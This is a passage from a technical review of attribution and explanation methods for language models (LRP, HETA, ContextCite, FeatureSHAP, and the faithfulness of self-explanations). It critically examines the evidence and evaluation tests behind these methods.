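The argument for curvature also has a weakness, because curvature helps where a slope is small but changing, and not where the function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues point out that ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) has a gradient of zero at (0, 0), although larger inputs would raise the output. The function is flat around that point, so its curvature is zero there too.

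For their main test, the researchers joined a passage from a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and explained the first token of the model's answer. They scored each explanation by taking the share of attribution on the relevant words of the science passage and subtracting the share on the story. The shares add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1. The published results for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, so they can't be the score the researchers define.

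HETA also has a large lead on soft perturbation measures, but Huang and Chan found that these depend heavily on the average size of an explainer's scores. On an ordinary deletion test with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, only just ahead of the next best method at 0.59. Integrated gradients scored 0.52.

The best evidence for HETA comes from activation patching on 2,000 examples. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured effects on the target's log-probability, compared with 0.53 without the gate. Strangely, a ranking derived from interventions alone reached only 0.62, even though the measured effects also came from an intervention.

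HETA is slow on long inputs because it masks every token in turn and computes second derivatives. It can save time by approximating the curvature and processing the input in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, but it may then miss connections between distant passages. Pramanik and colleagues report that these changes cut the time for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens from 1,280 to 610 seconds on GPT-J, with almost no loss on the deletion test. These times are hard to reconcile with the method as described, because masking every token would take about two million runs of the model, far more than their single processor could complete in 1,280 seconds.

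### Starting LRP from a whole response

LRP needs no altered inputs, so a longer response adds little computation. The user appends the response to the prompt, runs the model once, and starts relevance at every position where the model predicted a response token. One backward pass then explains the sum of the scores chosen at those positions. This works because each LRP rule for transformers multiplies the relevance it receives by factors that don't depend on that relevance, so the shares from different starting points add up. Explaining each response token separately takes one backward pass per token.

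The choice of starting quantity is less obvious. The log-probability of "New York" is ln(0.76) = −0.27, close to zero because the model was confident. If relevance were exactly conserved, the scores would have to add up to −0.27, so a confident answer would have almost no total relevance to distribute. AttnLRP usually starts from logits instead. But the logit for "York" may be as large as the logit for "New", and then half of the relevance would explain a token that was never in doubt.

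A difference between two logits fits the user's question better. The logit for "New" minus the logit for "Boston" equals ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and LRP can divide this number among the words that favored one city over the other. The user has to name the alternative, which is easy when there are two cities to choose between but hard when the output is a whole paragraph.

LRP also has no rule for the step where the system picks a token. When it explains "York", most of the relevance may stop at the generated token "New". The user can run another backward pass from the prediction of "New", but must decide how much weight to give the second explanation. To explain the whole span "New York", the user starts from both predictions and keeps only the relevance that reaches the prompt, discarding the part that stops at "New".

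### Training an explainer in advance

Companies that check thousands of responses from a closed model may not want to pay for hundreds of altered prompts per response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves most of the cost to the beginning. The researchers collect prompts and responses from the model, then use them to train a small network, the energy-based surrogate. It learns to give a low number, called the energy, to sentences from a prompt and response that belong together, and a higher number to mismatched sentences. Some mismatches pair part of a prompt with part of the wrong response, so the surrogate has to use content and not only the model's style.

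A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences that explain a chosen response sentence. Its training minimizes

E(selected sentences, target) − E(other sentences, target) + λ · (amount selected),

where E is the energy and λ penalizes long selections. The selected sentences should fit the target well and the remaining ones badly. After training, the interpreter explains a new response without contacting the original model.

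Training used 20,000 queries. The researchers' version of LIME used 1,000 for each prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries overall beyond 20 prompts, but it is less faithful. The table shows results for biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts. Each number is how well the selected facts alone preserved the target sentence, minus how well the remaining facts preserved it.

| Method | Logical implication | Similarity of meaning | Log-probability |
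|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, sentence level | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better than the interpreter on all three measures, and a simple program that looked for facts whose words reappeared in the target sentence did better on two. Biographies that repeat their facts almost word for word are easy for word matching, but they should be easy for the interpreter too.

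A more basic limitation is that the surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together. If a document contains the right answer but the model ignored it and relied on its training, the sentence and the answer still go together, so the interpreter may name the sentence as the source. The researchers describe their method as observational, not causal. It can suggest which sentences to test by removal with almost no extra computation, but the removal test is still needed.

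The methods therefore demand very different things from a user.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Text is enough | About one to ten runs per unit of text, in each round |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | 32 or more runs |
| HETA | Internals | One masked run per token, plus second derivatives |
| LRP | Internals | One or two forward passes and one backward pass |
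| Energy-based interpreter | Text is enough | No runs of the model after 20,000 training queries |

### Which passage, and how

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "source". A contributive source caused the model to write a statement, and a corroborative source supports the statement. When a model misreads a document, a passage can be a contributive source without being a corroborative one. For example, if a report gives a company's losses and the model presents them as profits, removing the passage about losses would change the statement, but no passage supports it.

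The difference can help catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest for one of the model's answers, and asked whether they showed the answer to be correct. On two question datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving the model the whole context.

Even a perfect contributive score does not show how the model reached its answer. In the "New York" example, the model may have used the meaning of the sentence about the head office, or it may have copied the city closest to the company's name. Removing the sentence lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.36 in both cases. A researcher could distinguish these cases by rewriting the sentence so that another city is closer to the name, or by tracing and changing the components that carry the information. LRP's scores for neurons and attention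 heads can guide that search inside the network, but on their own, its scores for input tokens have the same limitation as ContextCite's.

### When the model reasons first

The "York" problem gets much worse when a language model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as many do. If the reasoning ends with "so the head office is in New York", the answer that follows is almost certain whatever the prompt contains. With the reasoning held fixed, every passage in the prompt may get a score near zero for the answer.

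One remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer as one response. The total then includes the prompt's effect on every phrase of the reasoning, even wording that had no bearing on the conclusion. A thousand tokens of calculation can outweigh the two tokens the user cares about. Another remedy is to give credit to earlier generated text and trace that credit further back. Nguyen mentions CAGE, a 2025 method by Walker and Ewetz that accounts for how earlier generated text influences later text.

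The user's real question is often how the prompt affects the answer across all the reasoning that the model might have written:

p(answer | prompt) = Σr p(r | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, r),

where r runs over every possible chain of reasoning. Nobody can add up all of these terms, but the model can write a sample of chains for each altered prompt, and the user can count how often the answer appears. With 32 altered prompts and 20 chains for each, this means generating 640 full responses. ContextCite's usual method only has to score one existing response 32 times. MExGen's text-only version already generates a new response each time, so it can let the reasoning change and compare only the final answers. With one response per altered prompt, however, a difference may be due to chance.

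Neither LRP nor HETA avoids this problem, because each explains only the chain the model generated. They can show which tokens influenced a step in that chain, but not whether the model would have reached the same answer through a different one.

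## Do the explanations help people predict or correct a model?

Another way to judge an explanation is by what people can do with it. If it shows how a model reaches its outputs, reading it should help someone predict the model's output on a related input. In a prediction test, an observer predicts that output first without the explanation and then with it, and the gain in accuracy measures what the explanation added. Researchers call this property simulatability. Unlike a deletion test, a prediction test can use ordinary text instead of broken text.

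The result still depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. The two-input network from the first section outputs 3 at (2, 1). Suppose an observer knows that output and the score of x1, and assumes that halving x1 halves its score.

| Explanation | Score of x1 | Prediction if x1 is halved | Prediction if x1 is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
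| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Actual output | | 3 | 2 |

The basic LRP rule makes the right prediction for the small change, while leave-one-out makes the right prediction for the large one. A tester who used only one kind of change would therefore conclude that whichever method predicted it correctly is the better explanation.

### Predictions by students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of prediction test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input, before and after seeing an explanation of the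 original output.

Some earlier studies asked people to predict the model's output for the same inputs that the explanations covered, which is trivial with LIME because its display includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They also balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that students couldn't do well by giving the true answer. They required a prediction every time, whereas the earlier experiment with anchors had allowed "I don't know", which favors rules that apply to few cases.

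One model judged sentences from film reviews, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the review model's outputs and 70.7% of the census model's. The table shows the change after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the model's answer. The prototype method compares the input with the most similar of a set of learned cases.

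| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| Prototypes | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on the census data made a statistically significant difference. A plausible reason is that every census record has the same features, so what a student learns about education or working hours from one record applies to the next. A word that LIME highlights in one review may not appear in another.

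When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, only prototypes in the counterfactual test had a significant effect, a gain of 9.5 points. The prototype network itself classifies inputs by their similarity to learned cases, so its explanations are not post-hoc. This fits Rudin's argument for building models that people can understand, although it is a single result.

Even these two positive findings are weak. The researchers made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one of them would look significant by chance. No group reviewed the examples a second time without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains, although the small changes for most methods suggest that it helped little. The study may also have missed real gains, because the intervals are wide enough that LIME could have helped with film reviews by as much as ten points.

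The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, yet they did not clearly improve predictions for either kind of data. Surveys of whether people find an explanation useful can therefore give very different results from tests of whether they can use it.

### What programmers say about highlighted prompts

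*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used such a survey to evaluate FeatureSHAP, a Shapley explainer for language models that write or summarize code. FeatureSHAP splits a prompt into meaningful units, such as one requirement or one block of code, and runs the model with different combinations of them. It scores each unit by how much including it makes the new output resemble the original. Working with whole units also saves time. For code written by GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 51 for TokenSHAP, which scores every token.

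The researchers recruited the survey's 37 participants from their own academic network. Eighteen were PhD students, eight were master's students and only seven worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples of a prompt and the model's output, with the prompt's units highlighted according to their scores. They rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and usefulness. The overall median was 4 on both measures, whether the task was writing code or summarizing it.

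For faithfulness, participants rated whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. They could see only the prompt and the output, so they could judge whether the highlighting looked reasonable (its plausibility) but not whether the model had relied on those parts. For usefulness, they rated whether they thought the highlighting would help them accept, change or reject the output. Nobody measured whether it helped them find a bug or compared the highlighted prompts with unhighlighted ones. One participant worried about wrongly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Measuring accuracy could have shown how often that happens.

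Vitale and colleagues tested explainers by inserting an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves. They kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same, so a good explainer should give the inserted sentence a score near zero. In a harder version, they inserted a requirement from a different programming task. The table shows the average score of the inserted text when GPT-4.1-nano wrote code. The last row shows scores that a second language model estimated from the prompt and output.

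| Method | Irrelevant sentence | Requirement from another task |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Random scores | 0.180 | 0.163 |
| Second model's guess | not tested | 0.014 |

FeatureSHAP clearly beat TokenSHAP, but the test favors FeatureSHAP in one respect. The researchers kept only prompts where removing the inserted text from the full prompt changed nothing, and that removal is one of the comparisons that a Shapley value averages. The guessing model did about as well as FeatureSHAP in this case without running the first model, so common sense about programming is enough to pass the test. On most of the other models, FeatureSHAP did somewhat better than the guesses.

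### Can a prediction test work for whole texts?

An entire summary is much more difficult to predict than a yes-or-no answer, so Urban (2026), in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, made the task multiple choice. Urban gave a language model, acting as judge, a news article and five summaries, and asked it to pick the one written by the model DistilBART. Beforehand, the judge received a few examples of DistilBART's output, either alone or with the sentences or phrases that MExGen had scored highest.

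The judge was right 6.2% of the time without explanations and 4.2% to 4.5% of the time with highlighted phrases. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so we can't learn much about MExGen from these results. The judge chose the summary by Llama 3 in more than 80% of cases, apparently because that summary was the most fluent.

The experiment does show that a prediction test can depend on information that attributions don't provide. For one article about a cake competition, all the candidates that summarized the article drew on its first two sentences. Even a perfect attribution to those sentences would not have been enough to pick out DistilBART's summary, because the candidates differed in style. A fairer test would be to have people predict how the summary would change if one of those sentences were different.

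### Using relevance to correct a model

Online workers have repaired a classifier by deleting misleading words that LIME had highlighted. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* instead uses LRP scores to change models automatically while they write. These models answer questions about images or sound recordings and sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not there. The researchers suspected that the models relied too much on text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, AttnLRP gave the image only about 10% of the relevance.

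Before the model writes each token, the method adjusts the keys and values in its attention layers in a few small steps, usually seven. Each step reduces

−(1/|P|) · Σi log si + λ · KL,

where P is the set of image or sound tokens, the sum runs over those tokens, and si is token i's share of the relevance after a softmax. The KL term penalizes large changes to the model's next-token probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method discards the adjustments after each token, so the model's weights never change. Its developers call it LIME, but it has nothing to do with the surrogate method of that name.

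The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on a test of whether it can tell if an image contains a particular object, averaged over three levels of difficulty. For LLaVA's own captions, it also shows the share of sentences that mention an object that isn't in the image and the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention. MemVR and V-ITI are rival methods that also work without further training.

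| Method | Yes/no accuracy | Sentences with a false object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.8% | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| MemVR | 86.9% | 46.6% | 80.8% |
| V-ITI | 87.0% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| Relevance-guided | 87.9% | 42.7% | 72.0% |

The improvement over the unmodified model is large, but the lead over the best rivals on yes/no questions is less than one point. The captions mentioned fewer false objects but also fewer real ones, so some of the gain may come from saying less. The two Qwen image models tested were exceptions, with captions that mentioned fewer false objects and more real ones. On questions about whether a sound occurs in a recording, Qwen2-Audio improved from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest version, compared with 59.5% for a rival method. Optimizing at every token makes the method slower than ordinary generation.

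### Does the correction prove that the scores are right?

To check whether the gain depended on which tokens received more relevance, the researchers raised or lowered the relevance of different groups of tokens and kept everything else the same. All the questions in this check were about objects present in the image.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raise a random set of tokens | 83.4% |
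| Raise all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Raise only the tokens showing the object | 92.1% |
| Lower only the tokens showing the object | 79.8% |

This is good evidence that the scores are connected to something that affects the answer. If relevance were noise, raising it on the object would not help more than raising it elsewhere. The main method also raised the object's share of the image's relevance from 27% to 35% without being given the object's location, even though the formula on its own favors spreading relevance evenly over the image.

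Because the right answer in this check was always "yes", an adjustment that simply made the model more likely to say "yes" would also have raised accuracy. Such a bias can't explain the improvement on the full test, which includes questions about absent objects, but the researchers made these comparisons only on the "yes" questions. It is also puzzling that raising the relevance of the random set did almost nothing. That set had as many tokens as the image, and an image usually takes up many more tokens than a short question, so most of the set was probably image tokens.

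A second analysis tracked 100 of these questions individually. The method corrected 23 of the 34 wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The image's share of the relevance rose by an average of 0.12 when the method corrected the answer and 0.03 when the answer stayed wrong. However, the researchers calculated relevance for whichever answer the model gave. When the answer changed from "no" to "yes", they were explaining a different score, which may account for part of the larger rise.

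Even without these problems, success at correction would not prove that the relevance scores are faithful, because an inaccurate score can still change the output in a helpful direction. To show that AttnLRP's accuracy matters, the researchers would need to test other attributions, such as gradient times input, with the same procedure. If a less faithful method reduced hallucinations just as well, the improvement would be due to making the model use the image more, rather than to AttnLRP's accuracy.

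### Asking the model to explain itself

Users can also ask a language model to explain its answer in words. A written explanation can express a rule that a list of scores can't, for example that high blood pressure matters only in older patients. Producing one requires no access to the model's internals and no altered inputs. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it may not describe the computation behind the answer.

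Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the prediction test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes/no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The related question came from a real record that differed in at most two features, which avoided unnatural inputs. Five other language models played the observer and predicted the answer to the related question, with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated

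gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. By subject, gains ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

A model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question can't be predicted perfectly, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78%, while the actual gain was 36%.

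The explanation left all five observers with the wrong prediction in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight.

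The most informative comparison was between each model's own explanation and a substitute from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
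| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a model's own explanation was always better than another model's, and take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the differences were small. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no information about how the first one worked. Most of the help therefore came from a sensible reason for the answer, which any capable model could supply. Because models tend to reason alike, an explanation can pass the prediction test without describing what happened inside the model it is supposed to explain.

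These observers were language models, and people might use the explanations differently. The study compared only written explanations, so it doesn't show whether they predict behavior better than LIME, SHAP or LRP scores would. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that MExGen beat models' own rankings of their input. That finding is compatible with these results, because a model may be bad at ranking the sentences it relied on but still able to state a rule that roughly fits its behavior.

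In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make written explanations more faithful. They give the model a hint that contradicts its explanation, measure how far its prediction shifts, and revise the explanation to increase the shift. Intervening on the model this way tests the explanation better than asking whether it sounds right. But a model may follow a forceful hint about something it had ignored the first time, so a large shift doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation described the original decision.

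Monitoring what models write may also become less informative if they start solving hard problems without visible reasoning. A model could still write an explanation afterward, but readers would have no written steps to compare it with. LRP can trace computation that the model never writes down, which is a good reason to develop it further. However, most of the evidence for it comes from much easier tasks, such as choosing a verb form or answering a question about a picture.

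### From finding shortcuts to certifying decisions

Attributions are most useful for finding shortcuts, because a wrong lead takes little effort to rule out. If a heatmap highlights a copyright tag or the snow behind a husky, a developer can edit the image and see whether the output changes. Heatmaps can therefore help even if only some of them lead to the right experiment. A heatmap that highlights nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since the method may have missed the shortcut.

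Using attributions to check the sources of a statement is reasonable for similar reasons. An attribution can direct a reader to three sentences in a long report. The reader can judge whether those sentences support the statement, and can remove them and run the model again to see whether they influenced it. The evidence that this helps people is weaker than the evidence that the scores can find influential passages. MExGen's user study and the FeatureSHAP survey both recorded participants' opinions, not whether they caught more errors.

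Certifying a decision requires much more than an average gain in a prediction test. A bank that tells an applicant why a model refused a loan needs the reasons to be right for that applicant. Rudin's objection that users can't tell which explanations are wrong is strongest here, and none of these studies resolves it. If no readable model is adequate, the bank can at least test each stated reason by changing that fact in the application and running the model again. This would show how the changed facts affect the decision, but not whether the list of reasons is complete.
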